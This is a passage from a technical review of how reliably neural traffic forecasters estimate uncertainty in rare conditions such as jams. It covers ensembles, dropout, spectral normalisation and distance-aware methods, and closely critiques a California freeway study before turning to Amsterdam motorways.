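# How reliable neural forecasters are in rare operating conditions, from traffic congestion to record weather

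## Operating regimes, scarce data and the two kinds of forecast uncertainty

Neural forecasters are neural networks that predict a quantity's future values from its recent ones. Researchers build them for electricity demand, river levels, weather and road traffic. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its forecasts closely fit a historical record. Such records consist mostly of ordinary conditions, but people often need forecasts most in rare ones, such as when a river floods or demand for power nears the limit of supply.

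On a motorway, for example, traffic may move at about 100 km/h for most of a working day, jam for an hour or two and then recover. The forecaster uses recent detector readings to predict the speed, or the flow in vehicles per hour, a little later. Ramp signals and detour advice depend on these forecasts, and *A Bayesian approach to quantifying uncertainties and improving generalizability* (Sengupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) puts the useful range at five minutes to an hour ahead. The task is usually easy, because the speed in half an hour will be close to the speed now. It is harder during flow breakdown, the abrupt shift from free flow to congestion, and during the return to free flow. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025) notes that research on breakdown has concentrated on the onset and has typically not measured the accuracy of recovery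 forecasts.

Two network designs are common in this work. A recurrent neural network processes readings in time order and passes an internal state from each step to the next, so earlier readings can affect later forecasts. Its best-known variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control how much of the stored state to erase, how much new input to store and how much to pass on. A graph neural network represents the road system as points joined by links and updates its description of each stretch of road using those of neighbouring stretches, so a queue downstream can change the forecast upstream. Both designs usually use the same parameters at three in the morning as in the evening peak.

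### Regimes, imbalance and scarcity

An operating regime is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in a similar way, such as free flow or congestion. The analyst chooses where one regime ends and the next begins. Under one rule, a detector is congested when its speed falls below a fixed fraction of its median free-flow speed. Li, Knoop and van Lint (2024) explain in *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states* that speed is a better marker than flow, because flow, the number of vehicles passing per hour, is low both on an empty road and in a heavy jam. Sengupta and colleagues used time of day for part of their analysis and labelled the ten hours from 8:00 to 18:00, or 42% of the day, "high flow or congestion". Elsewhere in the same study they put peak congestion at about 6% of the training data, so a regime's rarity depends a good deal on where the analyst draws its boundary.

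Regime imbalance is a large difference between regimes in their share of the training data. The idea comes from classification, where a model assigns examples to categories. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, reports no agreed threshold for imbalance in classification, but suggests that most practitioners would call a ratio below 2:1 marginal, about 10:1 modest and above 1000:1 extreme. Speed is a continuous quantity, so it has no categories to count. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* (2025) describes one substitute, a "relevance function" that scores every target value to separate rare values from normal ones. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) argues that regression, the prediction of continuous quantities, lacked even a well-defined notion of balance.

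A scarce regime is one with few independent examples in the training data, whatever percentage of the data they make up. Weiss distinguishes relative from absolute rarity by comparing a dataset of 10,000 rare and 1,000,000 common examples with one of 10 rare and 1,000 common examples. The proportions are identical, but the smaller dataset has only ten examples from which to learn the rare category. Weiss sets no fixed threshold for absolute rarity, because the number of examples a model needs depends on how many inputs it has and how complicated the pattern is.

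Readings taken minutes apart in one traffic jam nearly repeat each other, so a dataset contains far fewer independent readings of congestion than its total count. Sengupta and colleagues had a year of five-minute readings from one detector on Interstate 5 in California, 104,942 in all, and trained on 60% of them. Six per cent of the training set, about 3,800 readings, covers peak congestion. The training set spans some 156 working days, so if the road jams once per working day, those readings describe 156 jams of about two hours each. By a standard formula, *m* readings whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 24 readings per jam and a correlation of 0.8, each jam is equivalent to 1.24 independent readings, and the 3,800 readings to about 190.

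Subtypes of an operating condition are even rarer than the condition itself. Weiss gives the example of botulism, a rare case within the category of "sick" patients, which may itself be common. If one jam in twenty followed a crash, the motorway training data would contain about eight such jams.

Out-of-distribution conditions are unlike all or nearly all of the training data. A condition with no examples in the data is not necessarily out-of-distribution. Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, point out that a continuous value with few examples may have many examples at nearby values. If a record has no readings at exactly 43 km/h but thousands at 42 and 44, a network can interpolate, whereas it has no similar examples to draw on for a flooded carriageway. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy, since giving rare examples more weight in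 training requires at least a few of them.

### How imbalance can weaken a forecast

Training minimises a loss, usually the average error over all training examples. Suppose free flow makes up 94% of them and congestion 6%, and the loss is the squared error. Then

average loss = 0.94 × (squared error in free flow) + 0.06 × (squared error in congestion).

Halving the squared error in congestion, from 100 to 50, lowers the average squared error by only 3, the same as cutting the free-flow error by 3.2. Weiss makes the equivalent point about classification accuracy in *Mining with Rarity*. With a 90:10 split, performance on the common class counts nine times as much as performance on the rare one.

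Congestion still influences training, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the mean squared error is 16 in free flow and 100 in congestion, congestion supplies 6% of the examples but about 29% of the loss. A network with enough capacity can also fit both regimes well. The weighting does harm when improving the fit to one regime worsens the fit to the other, for instance because the network is small or training stops early. In classification the harm can be severe. Across 26 datasets, Weiss found that at imbalances between 5:1 and 10:1 the error rate on the rare class was more than ten times that on the common one. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes an extreme form, "minority collapse", in which a network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities whatever the input. The counterpart in traffic would be a network that recognises a jam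 but cannot tell a mild one from a severe one.

A shortage of examples would cause trouble even if the loss gave every regime equal weight, because estimates from small samples vary more. If single readings have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the mean of *n* independent readings has a standard error of 10/√*n* km/h, which is 0.33 km/h for 900 readings and 3.3 km/h for 9. Nine hundred readings from nine jams can give as imprecise an estimate as nine independent readings, if whatever made each jam unusual affected all its readings alike. Labelling errors also do more harm when data are scarce. In an illustration in Weiss's *Mining with Rarity*, four mislabelled points leave the learned boundary of a common case unchanged, while two make the learner miss a rare case entirely.

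A third mechanism is a pull towards common cases. Regularisation, which covers methods that keep a network from fitting noise, favours simple patterns over exceptions. For example, a simple estimator might average the observed jam speeds with ten imaginary readings of 100 km/h, which represent the network's prior leaning towards free flow. If real jams run at 40 km/h, 900 observations give an estimate of 41 km/h, while nine give 72 km/h. Neural networks don't add imaginary readings, but their shared parameters can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, with very few pictures of children aged 0 to 6. The network's internal features for those children strongly resembled its features for 30-year-olds, the best-represented group. Its features for age 30 were closer to those for age 1 than to those for age 17.

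Examples with nearby values can also help when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues compared a 100-category image task with the age task after giving both the same uneven distribution of examples. In the category task, error rose as examples became fewer, with a correlation of −0.76 between error and the number of examples. In the age task the correlation was only −0.47, but it strengthened to −0.83 when the researchers also counted examples at nearby ages. For traffic, this suggests that data on jams at 35 and 45 km/h should help with a jam at 40 km/h, and that counting readings at only one speed exaggerates the shortage. It also means the alarming figures from classification do not apply directly to forecasting.

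### What a point forecast estimates

Many forecasters output a point forecast, a single predicted value. Three averages of its error are standard. With *y* for the outcome and *ŷ* for the forecast:

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |*y* − *ŷ*|.
- The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (*y* − *ŷ*)², so large misses count for more.
- The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of |*y* − *ŷ*| / *y*, as a percentage.

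MAE, MAPE and RMSE can all look respectable for a useless forecaster. For example, a forecaster might always predict 100 km/h on a road where traffic moves at 100 km/h 94% of the time and at 40 km/h the rest. Its MAE is 3.6 km/h, its MAPE 9% and its RMSE 14.7 km/h, although every forecast during a jam is wrong by 60 km/h. In *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give this problem as the reason for testing on a balanced set, or with a measure that gives rare and common values equal weight.

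MAPE also gives more weight to errors at low values, because it divides each error by the outcome. Low speeds mean jams, but low flows also occur on empty roads at night, where errors of no practical importance can give a forecaster a poor MAPE.

The best forecast also depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that it is the mean of the predicted distribution under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the median of a version reweighted towards low values under percentage error. Suppose that on afternoons with the present detector readings the road has jammed to 40 km/h in 40% of cases and stayed at 100 km/h in the other 60%. The best forecasts are then 76, 100 and 40 km/h respectively, although traffic almost never moves at 76 km/h.

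Gneiting uses a simulated asset price to show that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the error measure. One forecaster knows the process and reports the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), a note on scoring Covid-19 forecasts, advises caution with mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) because it encourages forecasts that are neither means nor medians and are hard to interpret.

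A network trained on absolute error should forecast free flow whenever a jam has less than a 50% chance of occurring. Its errors in jams will then be large, and more data of the same kind will not fix them.

Ren and colleagues show that a network trained on squared error carries the training frequencies into its predictions and so underestimates rare values. If some readings fit a jam and free flow equally well, the forecast is 96.4 km/h with 94% free flow and 6% jams in the training data, but would be 70 km/h with an equal split. The network underestimates rare values only relative to that equal split. On the actual road, 96.4 km/h is the better forecast by squared error, while 70 km/h suits someone who cares equally about accuracy in both regimes.

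### Chance and ignorance

A traffic manager who sees only a forecast of 76 km/h cannot tell that the speed will probably be near either 40 or 100 km/h. A probabilistic forecaster instead predicts a distribution, often by estimating its mean μ and variance σ². The spread of that distribution has two sources.

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness that the given inputs cannot resolve, even with more data of the same kind. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) found the largest errors in congestion, and traced most of the remaining error to irregular jams on stretches without a detector. If two neighbouring detectors are miles apart, a queue can start between them, and the forecaster receives no sign of it until the queue reaches one of them. Ten more years of readings from those two detectors would not make the next such queue easier to anticipate,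 but a third detector between them would help at once. So large errors in a rare regime do not by themselves show that scarce data caused them.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. Li and colleagues give the example of fitting a bell curve, where 500 samples give consistent results but three leave the curve's centre and width highly uncertain. In principle, money should go to more data of the same sort or a better model to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and to new sorts of measurement to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Laña, Olabarrieta and Del Ser (2022), in *Measuring the Confidence of Traffic Forecasting Models*, doubt that anyone can separate the two in practice.

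The usual attempt at separation starts from the law of total variance. Suppose several plausible models exist, and model *i* predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Choose a model at random and draw *y* from its distribution. Under each model the average of *y*² is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so over all models it is E[σ²] + E[μ²], where E stands for the average. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[μ])², gives the variance:

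Var(*y*) = E[σ²] + Var(μ).

E[σ²], the average noise variance the models predict, estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Var(μ), the variance of their predicted means, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble produces the plausible models by training several networks on the same data from different random starting values, usually also shuffling the order of the examples. The forecast is the average of the networks' means. The networks give similar answers where examples are plentiful but disagree where they are few, because many different curves then fit about equally well and the random starts lead the networks to different ones. Timans, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-Based Traffic Prediction Across Cities*, use five networks, the recommended default, and take the standard deviation of their predictions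 as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Each network also has to learn a variance from a record that contains only outcomes. A common per-example loss is ½(*y* − μ)²/σ² + ½ log σ². A larger σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second, and the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar examples.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step to discourage overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also does this during forecasting and runs the network many times on the same input; Sengupta and colleagues used 50 runs. The spread of the mean forecasts estimates Var(μ), and the average of the predicted variances estimates E[σ²]. The method takes less computation than training five networks, but it only explores variations around one trained solution, whereas an ensemble can reach several.

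A worked example with five ensemble members shows the arithmetic. Speeds are in km/h and variances in (km/h)².

| | Free flow | Jam |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Each member's variance | 16 | 100 |
| Aleatoric part, E[σ²] | 16 | 100 |
| Epistemic part, Var(μ) | 2 | 200 |
| Total variance | 18 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 17.3 |

In free flow the squared distances from the average of 100 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and their mean is 2. In the jam they are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, and their mean is 200. Disagreement accounts for 11% of the total variance in free flow and 67% in the jam, as one would expect if the network had learned too little about jams. Five members are a small sample of all the networks that training could have produced, so some researchers multiply the disagreement by 5/4, which would give 2.5 and 250.

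### Why the estimate can stay low where data are scarce

The pattern in the table is not guaranteed. Suppose the true average speed in the jam is 50 km/h and the five members predict 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. Their variance is 2, the same as in free flow, but they are all wrong by about 20 km/h. The members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus their variance. Here that is 400 + 2 = 402, so the variance accounts for only half a per cent of the average squared error. In the table's jam, where the mean forecast is 50 km/h, the variance would account for all of it if the true average were also 50.

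Ensemble members are quite likely to make the same error in a regime with scarce data. They share a dataset, a design and a form of regularisation, and their predictions are all biased in the same direction, towards common cases. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the effect on an artificial curve that is hard to learn and almost free of noise on its left side, and simple but noisy on its right. A deep ensemble missed the true shape on the left, where its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high.

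The second half of that result follows from how a network learns to predict variance. The predicted σ² matches the average squared error on similar training examples, whatever the error's cause. If the true noise variance is 100 and the forecasts for those examples are all biased by 20 km/h, σ² tends towards 100 + 20² = 500. An analyst would then attribute most of the uncertainty in the jam to randomness and conclude that more data would not help, even though better data or a better model might remove the bias. Out-of-distribution conditions can be worse, because there are no training errors from them to raise σ².

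Ensembles also miss a second component, which is how much the forecasts would differ if the record contained a different year's jams. All members train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only random starts and example order. To measure this omission, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from their artificial process and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ten-member ensemble underestimated the variance they found, and so did an ensemble whose members were each trained on a resampled version of the data (the bootstrap). How much this matters is debatable. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) agrees that ensembles capture the part due to random optimisation, but its experiments suggest that this is the larger part. However, with only eight crash-related jams in the record, the forecasts could depend heavily on which eight they are, and an average over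 the whole dataset would not show this.

Larger networks do not necessarily solve the problem. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that estimated epistemic uncertainty can collapse as models grow, and suggests that this happens because a large network already behaves like an ensemble, so separate large networks differ little from one another. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide epistemic error into a "visible" part, which pooling the members removes, and an "invisible" part, which remains after pooling and includes the errors all members share. Both parts shrank as their models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement between members captured a growing share of the remaining epistemic error. This is mildly encouraging, but the result comes from language models with vast training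 sets, which are very different from a traffic network with eight crash-related jams.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for instance on data held out of training. For a rare regime, that means scoring its forecasts separately from the rest. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, needs the same check. But held-out data are also scarce for rare regimes. The quarter of the Interstate 5 record that Sengupta and colleagues kept for testing covers about 65 working days, and if one jam in twenty follows a crash, it contains only about three such jams.

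## A traffic-flow network on one California freeway

Sengupta and colleagues used their Interstate 5 record to compare three versions of a small recurrent network. They attribute part of the network's estimated uncertainty to traffic regimes with little training data. The network forecasts flow from earlier flow readings at the same detector. It has three LSTM layers of 20, 20 and 10 units, then four ordinary layers of 10, 10, 6 and 2, and it outputs a mean and a variance. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 50 times per forecast. The main results use a dropout rate of 2%, which switches off one or two of the 76 hidden units at a time.

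The plain version has no further constraint. The second adds layer normalisation, which rescales the signals entering each layer to a learned mean and spread. The third uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. On the quarter of the record used for testing, the three were about equally accurate, with RMSEs of 29.7, 29.8 and 31.0 and MAPEs of 11.1%, 10.7% and 11.4%, respectively.

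### Where the estimated uncertainty rose

The paper reports that low flow made up about 20% of the training data, or some 12,600 readings, over three times the 3,800 readings (6%) at peak congestion. It does not state how either category was defined, or whether the training set was one continuous stretch of the year or a random sample. A continuous stretch would cover 219 nights but only about 156 working-day peaks, so low flow would also have more separate occasions. A random split would draw on all 260 or so working days in the year, but it would also put readings from the same jam into both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy.

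In all three versions, the aleatoric estimate was generally higher when traffic flow was higher, which Sengupta and colleagues attribute to the chaotic behaviour of congested traffic. In the plain and layer-normalised versions, it also rose slightly between midnight and 6:00 and around the 8:00 peak. The epistemic estimate rose more clearly in those two versions, but specifically at low flow. The researchers suggest that both rises reflect the networks' limited knowledge of the two regimes.

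The epistemic results fit that explanation poorly. If scarce data drove the estimate, it should have risen more at the peak, which had less than a third as many readings. Traffic at three in the morning is also unlikely to be harder to learn than the morning peak, so a need for more examples probably doesn't explain its larger rise.

Another possible explanation is the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The paper measures how strongly the forecast responds to small changes in each past flow reading, and the plain network was most sensitive overnight and during the build-up from 6:00 to 8:00. A network that reacts strongly to small changes will probably also react strongly when dropout removes a unit, so its 50 runs will spread out. Scarce data might cause that sensitivity, but so might other things, such as the shape of the flow curve at those hours.

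A comparison between parts of the day also suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Sengupta and colleagues measured how widely the network's internal features scatter within each part of the day. Midnight to 6:00 and 18:00 to midnight each make up a quarter of the day, yet the plain network's feature variance was 1.13 in the first and 0.49 in the second. This evidence is indirect, because feature variance isn't forecast uncertainty and also depends on how much the flow itself varies. The study doesn't include a direct test, which would involve removing half the nights from the training set, retraining the network and checking whether the overnight epistemic estimate goes up.

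Sengupta and colleagues attribute the rise in aleatoric uncertainty to a shortage of data, but they define aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more data cannot reduce. By that definition, a shortage can raise only the estimate, because a network's predicted variance absorbs its forecasting errors whatever their cause. If that happened here, some of the uncertainty plotted as aleatoric is epistemic, and the split between the two is unreliable in the same regimes where they use it to diagnose scarcity. Alternatively, traffic at 8:00 may be harder to predict from past flow.

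### What "low flow" and "congestion" mean in this study

The closer analysis divides the day by clock time into low flow (midnight to 6:00), increasing flow (6:00 to 8:00), high flow (8:00 to 18:00) and decreasing flow (18:00 to midnight). Low flow in the early hours nearly always means an empty road. At 17:00 it could mean a standstill, but this division would count that as high flow, along with ordinary busy traffic and quiet Sundays. The detectors also recorded speed, but the network used only flow. The study therefore provides little evidence about jams, although a jam severe enough to reduce flow is the rare condition that matters most to a traffic manager.

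The authors also do not report error by regime; they give RMSE, MAPE and R² (the share of the variance in flow that the forecasts account for) only for the whole test set. Their plots show 95% bands for each kind of uncertainty, but they do not report coverage, either overall or by regime. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the network made larger errors where its estimated uncertainty was higher, or whether the bands were wide enough at the peak.

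### How spectral normalisation works

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. The spectral norm of *W* is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any input vector ξ:

σ(*W*) = max ‖*W*ξ‖ / ‖ξ‖, over all ξ ≠ 0,

where ‖·‖ means length. Spectral normalisation replaces *W* with *W*/σ(*W*), whose largest factor is 1. The spectral norm of several matrices applied in turn is at most the product of their separate norms, so limiting each layer limits the whole stack. A small disturbance in the input, such as a noisy reading, can then cause only a limited change in the output. The authors hoped that this would help the network at sites it had not seen.

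The method limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs, but not how much it can shrink them. Suppose a layer triples differences in one direction and halves them in another. Its spectral norm is 3, and dividing by that norm changes the two factors to 1 and 1/6. Two inputs that differ by 6 in the second direction then come out 1 apart instead of 3.

Spectral normalisation similarly reduced the variance of the network's features. Compared with the plain network, the variance fell by 58% in the low-flow hours, 55% in the increasing-flow hours, 57% in the high-flow hours and 62% in the decreasing-flow hours. Sengupta and colleagues interpret this tighter grouping as a sign of better generalisation. However, the reduction was almost the same in every period, and the low-flow hours still had about two and a half times the variance of the decreasing-flow hours. Spectral normalisation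 seems to have made the network less responsive everywhere, without specifically helping in regimes with little data.

### Lower uncertainty and larger errors at another site

To test the networks on unfamiliar data, the authors used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare daily flows at other detectors in the same district with those at the training site. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. They chose the detector that differed most and one with an intermediate difference. The first had many low flows of a kind absent from the training data, so the networks were tested on out-of-distribution inputs as well as scarce ones.

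The arrows in the table run from before to after retraining on 20% of the new site's data.

| | Plain | Layer-normalised | Spectrally normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate site, RMSE | 26.0 → 26.0 | 26.7 → 25.6 | 28.4 → 27.8 |
| Intermediate site, MAPE | 9.7% → 10.7% | 9.6% → 9.9% | 9.6% → 10.2% |
| Most different site, RMSE | 19.5 → 19.5 | 21.5 → 18.9 | 23.0 → 20.8 |
| Most different site, MAPE | 56.5% → 49.8% | 76.6% → 41.7% | 99.7% → 69.6% |

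Sengupta and colleagues call the accuracy acceptable because RMSE was no higher than at the training site. But flow varies much less at the most different site, where the published RMSE and R² values imply a standard deviation of about 110, compared with 198 at the training site. As a share of each site's standard deviation, the plain network's error grew from 15% to 18% and the spectrally normalised network's from 16% to 21%.

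The spectrally normalised network had the largest errors at the most different site by both measures, but also the lowest estimated uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic. Its MAPE before retraining was 99.7%, against 56.5% for the plain network. Always predicting zero vehicles would give 100%. The network did follow the larger movements in traffic well, with an R² of 0.956, so that comparison is a little unfair. Its high MAPE came from periods of low flow, when its forecast stayed at a constant value. If 5 vehicles pass and the forecast is 20, the error is 300%. The authors reasonably add that errors on a nearly empty road matter little for managing congestion.

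The constant forecast probably also explains the low uncertainty. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the network treated extreme low flows as small variations on the low flows it had seen in training and so gave them all the same forecast. A network that hardly responds to changes in its input is also likely to respond little when dropout removes a unit, so its 50 runs will agree even if the forecast is wrong.

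The paper counts the lower uncertainty as an advantage, arguing that someone might accept the slightly higher RMSE in return for more confident forecasts because the reduced uncertainty "enhances the model's reliability". It also notes that this advantage grew as the new site became less like the training site. But an uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is large when errors are likely to be large. It should normally rise on unfamiliar data, and a method whose estimates become lower there relative to those of the other networks gives a traffic manager less warning when more is needed.

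A hypothetical example shows how understating uncertainty lowers coverage. Suppose one network's errors have a standard deviation of 20, and it correctly predicts that figure. If the errors follow a bell curve, its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes. If another network's errors have a standard deviation of 23 but it predicts 10, its intervals are half as wide and contain only about 61% of outcomes. Narrower intervals would be an improvement if the plain network's were too wide. That is possible here, but we would need coverage figures to know.

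The study's one piece of evidence on this point goes against spectral normalisation. The training loss penalises confident errors, and on validation data from the training site, the spectrally normalised network had the worst loss of the three. The study attributes this to over-regularisation, meaning the constraint made the network too simple to fit the data well. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a model that has too little capacity, which fits badly but still has a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

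### What retraining changed

Retraining adjusted only the ordinary layers at the end of each network, plus the normalisation parameters in the layer-normalised version, and left the LSTM layers unchanged. At the most different site, it cut RMSE by about 10% for the spectrally normalised network and about 12% for the layer-normalised one, but barely changed it for the plain network. MAPE fell for all three networks at that site but rose for all three at the intermediate site. The authors point out that the training loss is based mainly on squared error, which gives little weight to the small flows that dominate a percentage error. Even after retraining, the spectrally normalised network had the highest RMSE at both sites.

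The spectrally normalised network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose at both sites, while the other two networks' estimates changed little. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the other two were overconfident and that the spectrally normalised network adapts realistically. The rise also suggests that its earlier estimate was too low. Only that earlier estimate would have been available at sites without local data, which are the sites they recommend the method for.

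Retraining gave the three networks examples of the low flows they had lacked, but the dropout estimates of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed in any of them. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment on data scarcity. If the estimates measured missing knowledge, they should have fallen, at least at the most different site. Keeping the LSTM layers fixed may have hidden some of the effect, but the result still makes it hard to treat the estimates as evidence of scarce data.

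### Making uncertainty grow with distance

Another group of methods combines spectral normalisation with an output layer whose uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from the training data. The best known is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with the distance between a new input and the training data. A network can achieve this if its hidden layers roughly preserve distances between inputs and its output layer turns distance in the hidden features into uncertainty.

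SNGP meets the second condition with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. With a single noise-free training example and a maximum variance of 1, the variance at distance *d* from that example is 1 − exp(−*d*²), which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The distance is measured between features, so if the hidden layers give an unusual input almost the same features as a familiar one, the variance will be near zero however strange the input is. This failure is called feature collapse.

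To prevent collapse, the hidden layers need a lower limit on shrinking as well as an upper limit on stretching:

*L*₁‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *h*(*x*) is the feature vector for input *x*, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are positive constants. Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper limit. SNGP obtains the lower one by working with residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output and so compute *x* + *f*(*x*). If *f* stretches differences by at most a factor *c* below 1, then inputs that start a distance *D* apart end up at least (1 − *c*)*D* apart. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, which appends the raw input to the features, so that two different inputs can never have identical features. The traffic network has stacked LSTM layers with no residual connections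 between them, and it has no distance-aware output.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested the two components separately and together on an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The model with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer stayed highly confident far from the data. The model with a Gaussian-process output but no spectral normalisation also stayed confident there, because of feature collapse. Only the model with both components became uncertain. The parallel with traffic flow is inexact because the problem was classification and uncertainty was measured by class probabilities instead of by dropout.

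Wizgall and colleagues come closer to the traffic study's design. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty and compare 17 methods' estimates with it. Adding spectral normalisation to Monte Carlo dropout made the features preserve distances much better, but the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty hardly changed (−0.006). Adding it to deep ensembles also made almost no difference to the correlation (+0.002), while four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features gained about 0.1. The datasets were tabular, not traffic records, but the result suggests that the traffic study's combination of dropout and spectral normalisation was unlikely to improve its epistemic estimate.

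In the same test, a version of SNGP with input-dependent noise was one of the two best methods. Its rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for a method that also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but has no spectral normalisation. The noise term comes from *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021), which also notes that SNGP captures uncertainty about how the features relate to the output, but not about the network parameters that produce the features.

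### Tests with less data and in new places

It is less clear whether distance awareness helps when data are scarce. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) forecast the paths of individual vehicles over six seconds, using recordings from Boston and Singapore. SNGP's most probable path was on average 4.53 metres from the true one with all the training data, 4.57 metres with half and 5.00 metres with a tenth. A successor with input-dependent noise and built-in traffic rules had errors of 4.15, 4.28 and 4.60 metres respectively.

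Training in a different city hurt the forecasts more than losing half the data. SNGP's error in Boston rose from 4.50 metres when it was trained there to 5.36 when it was trained in Singapore, and its successor's rose from 4.27 to 4.97. The successor's forecasts were better throughout, but its score for the whole predicted distribution worsened by almost the same amount as SNGP's (0.35 against 0.34). Manas and colleagues reported calibration error only for the full dataset, and they left the ordinary network out of the reduced-data and cross-city tests. Their results therefore show that traffic rules and a better noise model help, but do not show whether distance awareness helps or whether the stated uncertainty grew enough in the unfamiliar city.

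Deep ensembles remain hard to beat on unfamiliar inputs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran an image benchmark in which ensembles were among the best methods for recognising images very unlike the training set. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) altered the inputs of a regression task and a classification task and found ensembles more robust than deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes and differ in design from SNGP. SNGP's main practical attraction is that it takes less computation, since it needs only one network.

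Distance from the training data also doesn't capture some kinds of novelty. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested them on red ones. They scored each method by the chance that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was higher for a random red wine than for a random white one, so guessing would score 0.5. The SNGP variant scored 0.976, because most red wines are far from the white ones in chemical composition. The researchers then compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. Where they could calculate the true epistemic variance, it was still 1.36 times higher for the red wines, which had unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. The SNGP variant's score fell to 0.547, while a deep ensemble, the best method on this version of the test, scored 0.666.

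Traffic readings that are ordinary separately can also be unusual together. A flow of 20 vehicles in five minutes is ordinary at night and a speed of 15 km/h is ordinary in a jam, but the two together at midday may mean a blocked carriageway. A forecaster that receives only flow has even less evidence of the blockage, because the reading matches thousands from quiet nights and only the sudden drop before it is unusual.

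## The Amsterdam motorways: are traffic jams hard to forecast because they are rare or because they are random?

Li and colleagues studied the motorways around Amsterdam and concluded that randomness limits speed forecasts far more than a shortage of data does. They expect little improvement from more sophisticated networks or from more speed and flow readings of rare congestion, and think forecasters need new kinds of data instead.

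### A year of congestion on 193 links

The researchers divided nine motorways into 193 links of 400 metres each. They took speeds and flows from detectors in the road and averaged them over four minutes. The forecaster uses the past 60 minutes of both to predict the speed on every link over the next 40 minutes, in ten steps.

The training data came from 2018. The researchers kept a moment only if the speed somewhere on the network fell below 40 km/h within 20 minutes of it, which left 12,964 training and 1,830 validation samples. They tested the forecaster on 4,053 samples from spring 2019 and 3,163 from spring 2022, after the Dutch lockdowns, when there was less congestion.

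If traffic was sampled every four minutes, the samples from 2018 cover about 990 hours, or almost four hours per working day. Ordinary rush-hour jams are therefore common in this dataset. The dataset also includes the whole network whenever at least one link was slow, so traffic may have been flowing freely on many of the links in a sample.

Li and colleagues trained up to 15 graph neural networks from different random starts. Each predicts the speed on a link as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between zero and the speed limit, which they restricted to a single peak. Based on traffic theory, they designed the networks so that a link's forecast can use only links near enough for congestion to have spread from them in the time available, and so that upstream and downstream links are treated differently. They also trained one "histogram" network, which gives a probability for every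 1 km/h band and can therefore predict several peaks.

### How much of the error came from chance

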